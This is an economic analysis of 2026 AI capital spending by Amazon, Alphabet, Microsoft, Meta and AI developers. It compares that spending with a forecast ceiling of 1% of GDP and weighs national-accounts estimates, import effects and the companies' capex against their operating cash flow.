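By the end of September the four companies had spent a little over $515 billion. They would meet their combined guidance by spending about as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. But Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion to meet its own guidance, at least a fifth more than in the third quarter, and Meta would have to spend $49–59 billion. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

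Amazon looks likely to exceed its spending guidance. Subtracting the other three companies' spending from Fitzgerald's total leaves about $177 billion for Amazon's first nine months, so Amazon can spend only $43 billion in the fourth quarter if it is to stay within its guidance. If it spends as much as it did in the third quarter, its total for the year will be about $255 billion, or 0.78% of GDP. This calculation is rough because Amazon's guidance refers to cash spending and Fitzgerald's total includes leases.

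Amazon's own accounts support a figure above $200 billion. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion for the year to September and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. The difference is what it spent on property and equipment, after subtracting sales of old assets and incentives:

> $168.3 billion + $42.4 billion = $210.7 billion

The same calculation gives $115.9 billion for the previous twelve months.

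### Amazon and the 1% project rate

Cotra's ceiling is based on a project budget of 1% of GDP a year from a single payer. Amazon comes closest of the companies, with guidance for 2026 at about two-thirds of that rate. In the third quarter, it spent at an annual rate of $315 billion, or 0.95% of that quarter's GDP.

If GDP grows by 5% in 2027, 1% of it will be about $343 billion. Amazon would pass that amount by increasing its capex 56% from the $220 billion it has planned for 2026. That is slower than the 72% growth it has planned for this year, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). If Amazon spends $255 billion in 2026 instead, a 35% increase would be enough.

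The other companies would need larger percentage increases. Alphabet would have to raise its spending by about 72% from the middle of its range, Microsoft would have to double its spending, and Meta would have to spend nearly two and a half times as much. But Alphabet's capex has at least doubled from a year earlier in every quarter of 2026 so far, according to the quarterly figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

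Amazon's $220 billion differs from the spending Cotra imagined because it includes robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the third-quarter total. If that share held for the whole year, AWS would account for $143 billion, or 0.44% of GDP.

AWS also rents its machines to many customers, including the rivals Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon could therefore spend more than 1% of GDP in 2027 without any single AI project receiving close to that amount. Developers' computing bills are a better measure of how much each one spends.

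### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, or 0.12% of US GDP. OpenAI has planned about $50 billion for 2026, which is 0.15% of GDP and roughly three times its 2025 spending.

OpenAI's figure is less than a sixth of Cotra's 1% project rate and includes the cost of serving customers, but it is still well ahead of her schedule. She projected that the largest final training run in 2026 would cost about $1.8 billion in today's dollars, so a project costing five times as much would total $9 billion. If half of OpenAI's computing spending still goes to research and development, as in 2025, the company is spending $25 billion on it in a single year. Her schedule doesn't reach a $25 billion project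 until 2029. However, that $25 billion supports several models, so it isn't the cost of one project.

Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both trends continued, each company's annual rate of spending would pass 1% of GDP in the spring of 2028. Together they would then be spending roughly $700 billion a year, about as much as the four largest hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026. The two companies probably could not spend this much unless the supply of chips and data centres grew much faster.

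Some future spending is already under contract. Anthropic's share-sale filing lists computing commitments of $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). This is more than half of the $1.6 trillion that a five-year project at Cotra's limit would cost. But Anthropic will use much of that computing to serve customers, and a commitment becomes spending only as the company uses the contracted computing.

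### Why the two kinds of spending don't add up

Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on computing is rent, and much of that rent goes to hyperscalers, whose capex already includes the servers. Adding this rent to hyperscaler capex would double-count spending on the same machines. For example, if Amazon buys $10 billion of servers and Anthropic pays $3 billion a year to use them, the combined figure would be $13 billion in the first year, with another $3 billion added every year after that.

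Anthropic's cloud payments and commitments are large enough to distort a national total. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, from Where's Your Ed At, cites a source with knowledge of the bills and puts Anthropic's payments to AWS at $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. According to the investment firm InterCapital, Anthropic has since promised AWS more than $100 billion over ten years. Herrera reports that Anthropic has also committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing.

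Some of the money circulates between the same companies. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic before 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon has since added $5 billion and may invest up to $20 billion more. If Anthropic spends this money on renting AWS servers, and AWS uses the rent to buy more servers, the same dollars could appear as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, Anthropic's computing costs and Amazon's capex.

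Some of the rent goes to companies outside the five in the usual hyperscaler total. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's share-sale filing (quoted in Willison 2026). That comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter. The total should include SpaceX's capex but not Anthropic's rent, so that it counts those machines exactly once.

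Anthropic is also paying for some of its own infrastructure. It announced a $50 billion American building programme in November 2025, and Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing it. Purchases under that programme belong in a national total if no hyperscaler has already recorded them as capex.

### Forecasts for 2027

Amazon told investors in October that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly", but neither company gave an amount. Outside forecasts range from about $1 trillion for the four largest American companies to more than $1.5 trillion for the nine companies TrendForce tracks. The last column of the table below shows what Amazon's capex would be if it grew from $220 billion at the same rate as each forecast total.

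| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | Growth | Amazon in 2027, share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, four companies | $730 billion | about $1 trillion | 37% | 0.88% |
| Vanguard, probably five | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion | 42% | 0.91% |
| Visible Alpha | $790 billion | $1.2 trillion | 52% | 0.97% |
| TrendForce, nine companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | 60% | 1.03% |

Only TrendForce's growth rate would take Amazon just past 1% of GDP. But forecasts made before the start of a year have recently been much too low. IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet's 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026) reports that analysts had expected Alphabet to spend $115–120 billion in 2026 before the company announced a plan to spend $175–185 billion. Alphabet's capex in 2025 was about $91 billion, so the analysts had predicted growth of around 30%, but capex is now on course to more than double.

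Analysts also underestimated the later increases. Their average forecast for Alphabet was $187.8 billion just before the company raised its guidance to $195–205 billion in July, according to S&P Global (2026). In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the whole group's expected total at nearly $700 billion, which the companies' plans now exceed. TrendForce has already raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%, which adds nearly $100 billion to its total.

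Forecasts for a single quarter have been closer, and some were too high. Microsoft's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $45.2 billion, 11% below the $50.7 billion analysts expected, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Microsoft blamed late deliveries of data-centre capacity from other companies, and cut its plan for the calendar year from $175 billion to $170 billion. It said customers still wanted more computing than it could supply, so the shortfall probably doesn't mean Microsoft has become less willing to spend.

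Company guidance issued late in the year has been reliable. In October 2025, Alphabet expected to spend $91–93 billion that year, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), and its total for the year was within that range. The 2026 totals are therefore unlikely to change much, but a forecast for 2027 could easily be wrong by several hundred billion dollars.

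Vanguard's figures for later years deserve even less confidence. They stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030, so spending would almost stop growing after 2027. That could happen, but analysts also expected Alphabet's growth to slow sharply in 2026, and it sped up.

### AI, training and location

Companies don't report how much of their capex is for AI. Amazon comes close, attributing the $94.8 billion increase in its yearly purchases mainly to AI. If AI accounted for all of the increase and none of the rest, it made up 45% of the latest year's purchases. The true share is probably higher, because Amazon was already buying a lot of AI equipment in 2025.

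Microsoft reported that about three-quarters of its third-quarter capex went to short-lived assets, mainly processors (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). A year earlier, the share was half. But ordinary cloud services also need processors, and higher memory prices account for some of the increase. Alphabet put about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking and the rest into data centres, but it did not report spending on AI separately from spending on its other services.

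Capex also misses some AI spending. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost a total of $41 billion, and will start leasing the buildings in 2028 and 2029. The other investors' share, about $33 billion, won't appear in Meta's capex when the builders spend it.

The amount spent on training is even harder to find. OpenAI seems to have used about 5% of its own new computing for final training runs. If AWS's customers used the same share of AWS's new computing, about $7 billion of the $143 billion that AWS might spend this year would go to final runs. That would be 0.02% of GDP, split among several developers.

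The capex totals are also worldwide. Dividing $777 billion by US GDP gives 2.4%, but some of that money pays for data centres in other countries, so the companies' investment in the United States is a smaller share of GDP.

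## Evidence from national accounts: what to divide by what

Estimates of AI's share of GDP in 2026 run from about 0.8% to 2.7%. Most of the spread comes from counting different purchases, in different places and over different periods. One estimate also divides by world GDP instead of US GDP.

The lowest figure comes from Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026). The highest is based on a November outlook from Goldman Sachs, which Reuters summarises in *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The figures between these are two earlier ones from Goldman, two from the Harvard economist Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), and one from *The Compute Coalition*, by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The table also includes Vanguard's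 total for the hyperscalers.

| Source | Period | Spending counted | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | AI data centres, computers and networking in the US | US GDP | 0.8% |
| Goldman Sachs, August | 2026 | AI investment worldwide, $1 trillion | World GDP | 0.9% |
| Furman, above trend | Third quarter of 2026 | Data centres, computers and communications equipment in the US, minus the pre-boom trend | US GDP | 1.3% |
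| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | All computing infrastructure in the US | US GDP | 1.5% |
| Goldman Sachs, August | 2026 | AI investment in the US, $581 billion | US GDP | 1.8% |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | 2026 | The biggest US technology companies' spending, $670 billion | US GDP | about 2% |
| Vanguard | 2026 | Hyperscalers' capex worldwide, $777 billion | US GDP | 2.4% |
| Furman, total | Late 2026 | Data centres, computers and communications equipment in the US, $840 billion a year | US GDP | 2.5% |
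| Goldman Sachs, November | End of 2026, annual rate | AI hardware and intellectual property, over $900 billion | US GDP | about 2.7% |

### Purchases inside the United States

The national accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to construct a measure from broader categories. Epoch AI adds spending on computers, data-centre buildings and networking equipment.

For computers, the estimate starts with the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figure for business investment in computers and peripheral equipment, which includes ordinary office machines. It extends the category's 2015–2022 trend, as a share of GDP, to the present and attributes all spending above the trend to AI. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* and checked the official data against plans for individual projects. Growth in the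 category since mid-2023 also closely matches net imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

The figure for spending on buildings comes from a Census Bureau survey. Networking spending is harder to measure because the official category of communications equipment combines data-centre switches with telephone network equipment. Epoch AI therefore uses the sales and market share of one supplier, Arista, to estimate a world market of about $36 billion a year in late 2025. It assigns 70% of that to the United States, which is about $25 billion, or 0.08% of GDP. It then adds a separate estimate for some of Nvidia's networking equipment.

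The three parts came to about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Computing infrastructure had averaged about 0.7% before the boom, so the total is now about 1.5%.

The trend method underestimates AI spending if companies are buying fewer office computers to afford AI servers, because ordinary spending is then below its old trend. It overestimates AI spending if they are buying more ordinary computers than the trend implies.

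Furman uses the same trend years but includes all communications equipment, so his pre-boom baseline is higher. Subtracting the 1.3% of GDP above trend from his 2.5% total leaves a baseline of 1.2%, compared with Epoch AI's 0.7%. The above-trend figures largely exclude the baseline, and most of the remaining gap between 0.8% and 1.3% may be due to timing. Furman expects above-trend spending to reach 1.6% of GDP by the end of 2026, a rise of 0.3 points in one quarter. At that pace, above-trend spending would have been about 0.7% in the first quarter.

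Both figures may be too low because of gaps in the official data. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that existing methods probably miss some investment by the five companies behind most of the data-centre buildout. Goldman also thinks the statistics undercount semiconductor investment.

### Purchases by companies

Goldman Sachs starts with company accounts instead. In August, analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend $794 billion in 2026. Goldman subtracted their 2022 spending because it believes nearly all of the increase since then has gone to AI. Vanguard's series implies about $159 billion for 2022, which would leave roughly $635 billion for AI.

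Goldman then added other companies involved in AI, including private developers and Asian firms. For most of these it again counted only spending above the 2022 level, but it counted all spending by the private developers. The total was about $1 trillion, so companies other than the hyperscalers must account for more than a third of it. Where possible, Goldman left out finance leases, because the owner of a leased building or machine may already have recorded its cost.

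Finally, Goldman attributed $581 billion of the spending to the United States, based on announced project locations. The hyperscaler total therefore understates worldwide AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates US AI investment by about the same amount.

Some of these steps are hard to verify. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). If Amazon's spending on warehouses has grown since 2022, Goldman's method counts the growth as AI spending. Goldman checked its result with two other methods, one based on the profits of companies supplying the buildout and one on government investment and trade data. Both gave about $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the United States.

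As a rough calculation, if 70% of Vanguard's $777 billion pays for equipment and buildings in the United States, the U.S. part is $544 billion, or 1.7% of GDP. Subtracting 70% of the 2022 level leaves $433 billion, or 1.3%, the same share that Furman finds for the third quarter. Counting only U.S. spending and subtracting the 2022 baseline therefore explain nearly all of the difference between Vanguard's 2.4% and Furman's 1.3%. Furman's figure should be somewhat higher, since his data should also include purchases by companies outside Vanguard's total, but gaps in the official data could offset that.

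Phillips-Robins and colleagues make neither adjustment. They treat the biggest technology companies' $670 billion of investment as spending on computing clusters and compare all of it with US GDP. Their figure of about 2% reasonably measures these companies' investment relative to the US economy, but it overstates AI investment in the United States.

### Projections for 2027 and 2028

In August, Goldman Sachs projected that AI investment in the United States would be 2.5% of GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. It projected that worldwide AI investment would be 1.3% and 1.4% of world GDP in those years. Its stock analysts thought the 2027 spending forecasts were probably too low.

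Goldman's November outlook puts AI spending at an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, or nearly 4% of US GDP. The 2.5% that Goldman projected for 2027 three months earlier measures something different, so the higher figure does not by itself show that Goldman now expects a much larger boom.

The 4% figure is the rate at the end of 2027. If spending rises steadily from $900 billion to $1.4 trillion over the year, it averages about $1.15 trillion, or 3.4% of that year's GDP. According to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026), Goldman now expects $1.8 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2027, about a fifth more than its August projection implied. The same increase in the United States would raise the 2.5% figure to 3.0%.

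The remaining 0.4 points probably arise mainly because the November figure includes intellectual property as well as hardware, and the national accounts classify software as intellectual property. The total depends heavily on how much software is counted. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* adds all American software investment to computers and data-centre construction and gets more than $1 trillion a year, or 3.5% of GDP. Over $750 billion of that is software, much of which has little to do with AI.

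Any figure for 2027 is uncertain. Brandsaas and colleagues forecast data-centre investment of $360 billion that year if developers' new plans slow to a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, and $930 billion if the pace doubles. If GDP grows 5% in 2027, those amounts would be 1.1% and 2.7% of GDP. Goldman's August projection is near the top of that range.

### Why a large share can add little output

Economists can calculate GDP by adding up spending on final goods and services and adjusting for trade:

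> GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a $40 billion data centre in Texas, using $30 billion of imported servers and $10 billion of American construction work. Investment rises by $40 billion, or 0.12% of GDP. Imports rise by $30 billion, so GDP rises by only $10 billion, or 0.03%. Subtracting imports removes foreign production that the investment figure has already counted, and doesn't mean that imports shrink the economy.

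The United States relies heavily on imported AI hardware. American companies design most of the chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of them, and much of the server assembly takes place in Asia and Mexico (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). Federal Reserve staff calculate in *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026) that imports of high-tech equipment equaled almost 100% of American spending on such equipment by 2025. With exports subtracted, the share was about 60%, roughly twice its level before 2019.

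Furman used the Federal Reserve's main forecasting model to estimate how the above-trend investment, which had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, affected the economy. He assumed that 75% of this investment, or about 1% of GDP, went to imports. The import share was close to 90% for computers and 80% for communications equipment, but only about 10% for construction.

In his simulation, the buildout by itself raised GDP by about 0.3%. Simple subtraction gives a similar figure, although the model also includes the extra spending that the investment sets off and the higher interest rates that hold back other spending. Adding the rise in the stock market, which made households richer and more willing to spend, brought the total to 0.6%. The buildout would raise GDP by about 0.45% by the end of 2028 if above-trend investment stayed at 1.6% of GDP, and by 0.7% if that investment kept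 growing by half a percent of GDP a year.

Furman cautions that this is one model, and notes that trade data suggest an import share above 75%, which would make the effect even smaller. The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the services sold from new AI data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. An imported server can therefore contribute substantially to American output once it is running, even if buying it contributed almost nothing.

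AI's share of GDP *growth* is a different measure again. Soto and colleagues calculate a category's contribution to annualised quarterly growth approximately as:

> contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × 4 × growth over the quarter

A category that makes up 1.5% of GDP and grows by 10% in a quarter contributes 0.6 percentage points to annualized GDP growth. If it stops growing, it contributes nothing, however large it is. In a slow quarter, a small category can account for most of the growth. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reports Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software were 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth, before any subtraction for imports.

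Subtracting imports changes such figures considerably. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve economists attributed 0.73 points of the economy's 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI, or about a third, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Without that subtraction, AI would have accounted for more than half.

In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley attributes 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter to technology investment, counting all information-processing equipment, software and data centres. A narrower definition gives 44%, and subtracting net imports brings it to 36%. For the third quarter, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and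 semiconductors subtracted, so imports may have cancelled nearly all of the investment's contribution.

Gaps in the data can distort these calculations too. If statisticians subtract a chip as an import but never record it as investment, measured GDP falls by the price of the chip. Goldman expects AI investment to add 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth in 2027 excluding semiconductor investment, and 0.6 points including it.

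A comparison with Cotra's ceiling shouldn't subtract imports, because subtracting them doesn't change how much a developer spends. A company that pays $30 billion for servers has $30 billion less for other things, whether the servers are imported or made in the US.

Imports weaken the comparison with national projects such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Those projects relied mainly on American workers and factories, so their share of GDP was a fair measure of what the rest of the economy gave up. Furman estimates that AI investment worth 1.3% of GDP uses domestic production worth only about 0.3%. The strain on the rest of the economy is therefore smaller than the 1.3% figure suggests, though still real. Furman finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. A country that can import most of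 the equipment could probably sustain AI investment at a higher share of GDP than one that has to make it all.

### National or world output

Cotra chose national GDP because it offered reference points, but she was quite uncertain about the choice. In a discussion of the 2020 draft, she said that when she tried using world output instead, she wanted to lower the percentage because she expected coordination to be weaker across the world than within a nation.

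Goldman's figures imply that world GDP is about $111 trillion, or 3.4 times US GDP. Cotra's ceiling of $325 billion in 2026 is 0.29% of that. If she had applied her 1% to world GDP instead, the ceiling would be about $1.1 trillion. On her schedule, that would move the saturation date from 2042 to about 2046, or to about 2044 if the share were lowered to 0.5%. Using world GDP instead of US GDP changes the forecast less than using a doubling time of two and a half years instead of two.

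Using spending and GDP from the same region is especially important when comparing spending with the ceiling, because people can easily mix worldwide and American figures. Goldman's $1 trillion of worldwide investment is 0.9% of world GDP but 3.1% of US GDP. Its $581 billion of American investment is 1.8% of US GDP but 0.5% of world GDP. Depending on which figures are paired, the result ranges from about half to about three times the percentage in Cotra's ceiling.

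Which economy counts as "the largest" also depends on the exchange rate used. China's economy is larger than America's after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, but smaller at market exchange rates. Market rates are the better choice here because AI chips trade internationally, and low prices for local services in China don't make them cheaper.

### Nominal or real spending

The ceiling limits how much money an actor will spend, so the comparison should use nominal figures. Inflation-adjusted figures can produce a very different ratio. When statisticians adjust computer investment for quality, a server that does twice as much work for the same price counts as roughly twice as much investment. Real investment in computers has therefore grown faster than nominal investment, as Epoch AI notes, while real investment in data-centre buildings has grown more slowly than nominal investment because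 construction costs have risen.

A ratio of real investment to real GDP could thus keep rising even if companies spent the same share of their money on computers every year. The official real series also don't add up to real GDP, so the ratio isn't strictly a share of GDP.

Recently, however, demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). Knightley adjusts imports for the same reason. Part of the rise in AI's nominal share of GDP has therefore bought no additional computation. The higher prices still count as spending against the ceiling, but each dollar buys less of the computation the forecast requires.

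### A data centre abroad with foreign money

The Gulf states are offering energy and capital to AI developers, and OpenAI already has a Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that large projects there take about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, although war in the region could delay them.

Suppose an American developer builds a $40 billion cluster in the Emirates, with $30 billion from local investors and $10 billion of its own. Epoch AI's and Furman's measures would exclude it because the investment is outside the United States. Goldman's method would count the full $40 billion in its world total and none of it in its American total. The developer's capex might be $40 billion if it controls the site, or $10 billion or less if a separate company owns the site and leases it to the developer.

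If the cluster lasts five years, a 100-day training run on all of it costs about $2.2 billion, or 0.007% of US GDP. This calculation doesn't depend on the cluster's location or its investors' nationality, so a $325 billion run on such sites would reach the ceiling even if none of the investment appeared in the US national accounts.

Foreign money affects whether 1% of US GDP is the right ceiling, because Cotra based that figure on the burden one nation would accept. If foreign investors paid for half of a $325 billion training run, Americans would give up only 0.5% of their GDP. With costs split this way, Americans willing to give up 1% could support a run twice as large.

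Cotra's expectation of weak global coordination seems most convincing for governments, which would have to agree on a shared project and on who controls it. Private investors don't need such an agreement, since each can buy a stake for its own return. If companies continue to pay for most of the spending, a ceiling set below 1% of world output may be more realistic than one based only on a single country's GDP.

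### Which share to compare with the ceiling

The ratio that fits Cotra's definition is the cost of one actor's largest final training run, wherever it takes place, divided by the nominal GDP of the largest economy in the same year. None of the shares in the table above measures this, because they all cover many companies and many uses of computing.

The shares are useful for other comparisons. Goldman's 1.8% and Furman's 1.3% measure investment within the United States, so they are the right figures to compare with American railway or telecommunications investment. World AI investment as a share of world GDP is relevant to how fast the supply of chips can grow. A single payer's yearly spending on one AI project, divided by US GDP, is comparable with the 1% a year that Cotra allowed for a national project. The contribution after subtracting imports is the right measure of the effect on American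 jobs and output.

The national accounts have a category that covers the cost of a training run. Carpinelli and colleagues include model development in the research that counts as investment. But the statistics combine it with all other software and research, so they can't be used to find the cost of a single run.

An estimate of how much computing companies *use* is closer to what the forecast's ceiling measures than an estimate of how much equipment they buy. In *Measuring the AI economy*, Korinek and McKelvey estimate American spending on computing to develop and run AI models. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* reports their estimate as roughly $250 billion a year, or about 0.8% of GDP. Juniewicz's figure is also 0.8%, but this is a coincidence, since she counts purchases of equipment.

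If about 5% of that computing went to final training runs, as at OpenAI, all the final runs in the country would cost about $12.5 billion a year, or 0.04% of GDP. Korinek and McKelvey find that spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. If it kept growing at 140% a year and the 5% share stayed the same, the combined cost of all final runs would reach 1% of GDP in about four years. The cost of a single run would take longer to reach that level, unless one developer accounted for nearly all of the spending.

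## Whether cash flow or GDP share limits spending first

Cotra's forecast caps spending at a share of national output, but companies face a more immediate limit, the cash their own businesses bring in. The largest technology companies passed that limit in the third quarter of 2026, when their combined capex rose above their operating cash flow. They are covering the difference with outside funding, so how fast their spending can keep growing now depends partly on lenders and shareholders.

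### Cash flow as a share of GDP

Dividing operating cash flow by GDP puts both limits on the same scale. The table covers the twelve months to September 2026, when US GDP averaged about $32.2 trillion.

| Company | Operating cash flow | Share of US GDP | Cash capex | Share of US GDP | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $168 billion | 0.52% | $211 billion | 0.65% | −$42 billion |
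| Alphabet | $180 billion | 0.56% | $160 billion | 0.50% | $20 billion |
| Meta | $133 billion | 0.41% | $108 billion | 0.34% | $25 billion |
| Total | $481 billion | 1.49% | $479 billion | 1.49% | $2 billion |

The Amazon row uses Amazon's own figures. Alphabet's operating cash flow is the sum of the free cash flow and capex that Rijo reports. The Meta row is the sum of four quarters, starting with the last quarter of 2025, for which Meta (2026) reported operating cash flow of $36.2 billion.

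Over the year, these three companies spent almost exactly what they brought in, about 1.5% of GDP. In 2025 they had brought in 1.36% of GDP and spent 0.94%, so a margin of 0.4% of GDP disappeared in nine months.

No company in the table has an operating cash flow much above half of Cotra's ceiling. A training run at the ceiling would cost $325 billion, or 1.8 times Alphabet's operating cash flow for the year. Even if Alphabet put all of its operating cash flow into the five-year project around that run, it would need more than two-fifths of the money from other sources, such as the savings and borrowing that Cotra counted.

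A company is likely to run short of its own cash well before its spending reaches 1% of GDP. A government can tax and borrow against the whole economy, so a share of GDP is a more natural limit on its spending.

A single training run today is far below both the cash-flow and GDP-share limits. The largest run of 2026 would cost $0.7–2.4 billion, roughly 1% of Alphabet's or Amazon's operating cash flow. The companies' cash is under strain because they are building data centres for many models and customers.

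### Epoch AI's forecast of the crossing

In June 2026, Epoch AI used company filings to compare the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with their combined cash capex. It fitted a constant growth rate to each series from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year and cash capex about 70%. If both trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026.

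The crossing date depends somewhat on the data used in the fit. Starting the cash-flow series anywhere from early 2022 to mid-2023 puts the crossing between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter, because some companies, such as Amazon, collect much of their cash at the end of the year.

The companies also had very different dates on their own trends:

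| Company | Crossing on Epoch AI's trend | What had happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Before June 2026 | Capex was 174% of operating cash flow in its 2026 fiscal year |
| Amazon | Around June 2026 | Free cash flow was negative over twelve months |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative in the second and third quarters, positive over twelve months |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Negative in the third quarter, positive over twelve months |
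| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still positive |

Epoch AI excluded new finance leases from capex because they require little cash when a company signs them. This matters most for Microsoft, which uses such leases more than the others do. In the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft's capex including finance leases was $37.5 billion, more than its operating cash flow of $35.8 billion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026). On Epoch AI's trend, which excludes those leases, Microsoft's capex doesn't exceed its operating cash flow until almost three years later.

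### Free cash flow in the third quarter

The companies' combined capex overtook their operating cash flow about when Epoch AI expected. 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉* (2026) reports third-quarter free cash flow of minus $33.5 billion for Amazon, minus $9.1 billion for Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion for Meta and plus $18.6 billion for Microsoft, a total of minus $26.1 billion. Including Oracle would probably lower the total further, because its capex far exceeds its cash flow.

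Reports of the companies' results give the same figures for Alphabet (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*) and Meta (Xinhua, 2026, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*). Meta had generated $10.6 billion of free cash flow a year earlier. Amazon's release measures free cash flow over twelve months. That figure fell from $11.2 billion for 2025 to $1.2 billion for the year to March 2026 (Amazon, 2026), and then to minus $42.4 billion for the year to September.

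One could also date the crossing to the second quarter, the early end of Epoch AI's range, since Alphabet's free cash flow had already turned negative by then. But Meta's was still slightly positive, at $784 million (Meta, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh expects 2026 to be the first full calendar year in which the five companies' capex exceeds their combined operating cash flow.

A single quarter's cash flow can be misleading, and AI spending alone doesn't explain why Alphabet's free cash flow was negative. Its operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier even though its operating profit rose 30%. Rijo reports that changes in items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and taxes absorbed $17.4 billion of cash. Without that, free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion. Some of the cash went into inventory at a time when Alphabet was selling more of its own AI chips to other companies.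 The quarter also included a $5.2 billion payment for an EU fine.

Amazon's shortfall is harder to dismiss. Its operating cash flow rose 29% over the year, faster than Epoch AI's trend for the group, but its purchases of property and equipment rose 82%. However, the latest quarter probably looks somewhat worse because Amazon's annual shopping event fell mostly in the second quarter this year instead of the third.

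A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all reported profits for the quarter. A company pays for a server at once but spreads its cost over several years in its accounts, so rapid growth in purchases reduces cash long before it reduces profit by the same amount.

### Where the outside money comes from

The companies began raising money well before their capex exceeded their operating cash flow. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, calculates that new debt at the five hyperscalers rose from 9% of capex in their 2024 fiscal years to 32% in the year to mid-2026. Their total debt reached about $700 billion. Companies also need free cash flow for dividends and share buybacks, so they may want to borrow while it is still positive.

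Much of the borrowing is in ordinary bonds. Meta's long-term debt grew from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Amazon sold $25 billion of bonds in one recent issue. Investors ordered 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in an issue in March. Demand is still comfortable but seems slightly weaker.

A company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares, but its existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the business. In June, Alphabet announced share sales of $84.75 billion, the largest such deal by any listed company. About $45 billion was for general purposes, including AI capex, and most of the rest was to cover taxes on employees' share awards. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from shares and $28.7 billion from bonds, four and a half times its cash shortfall for the quarter, evidently to fund later spending as well.

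Companies can also use a data centre without buying it. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the usual arrangement. Several investors set up a company, often a joint venture or a *special-purpose vehicle* (a company that exists only to own a particular asset). The new company borrows money, often from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and the public bond market, and then builds the data centre. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the investment.

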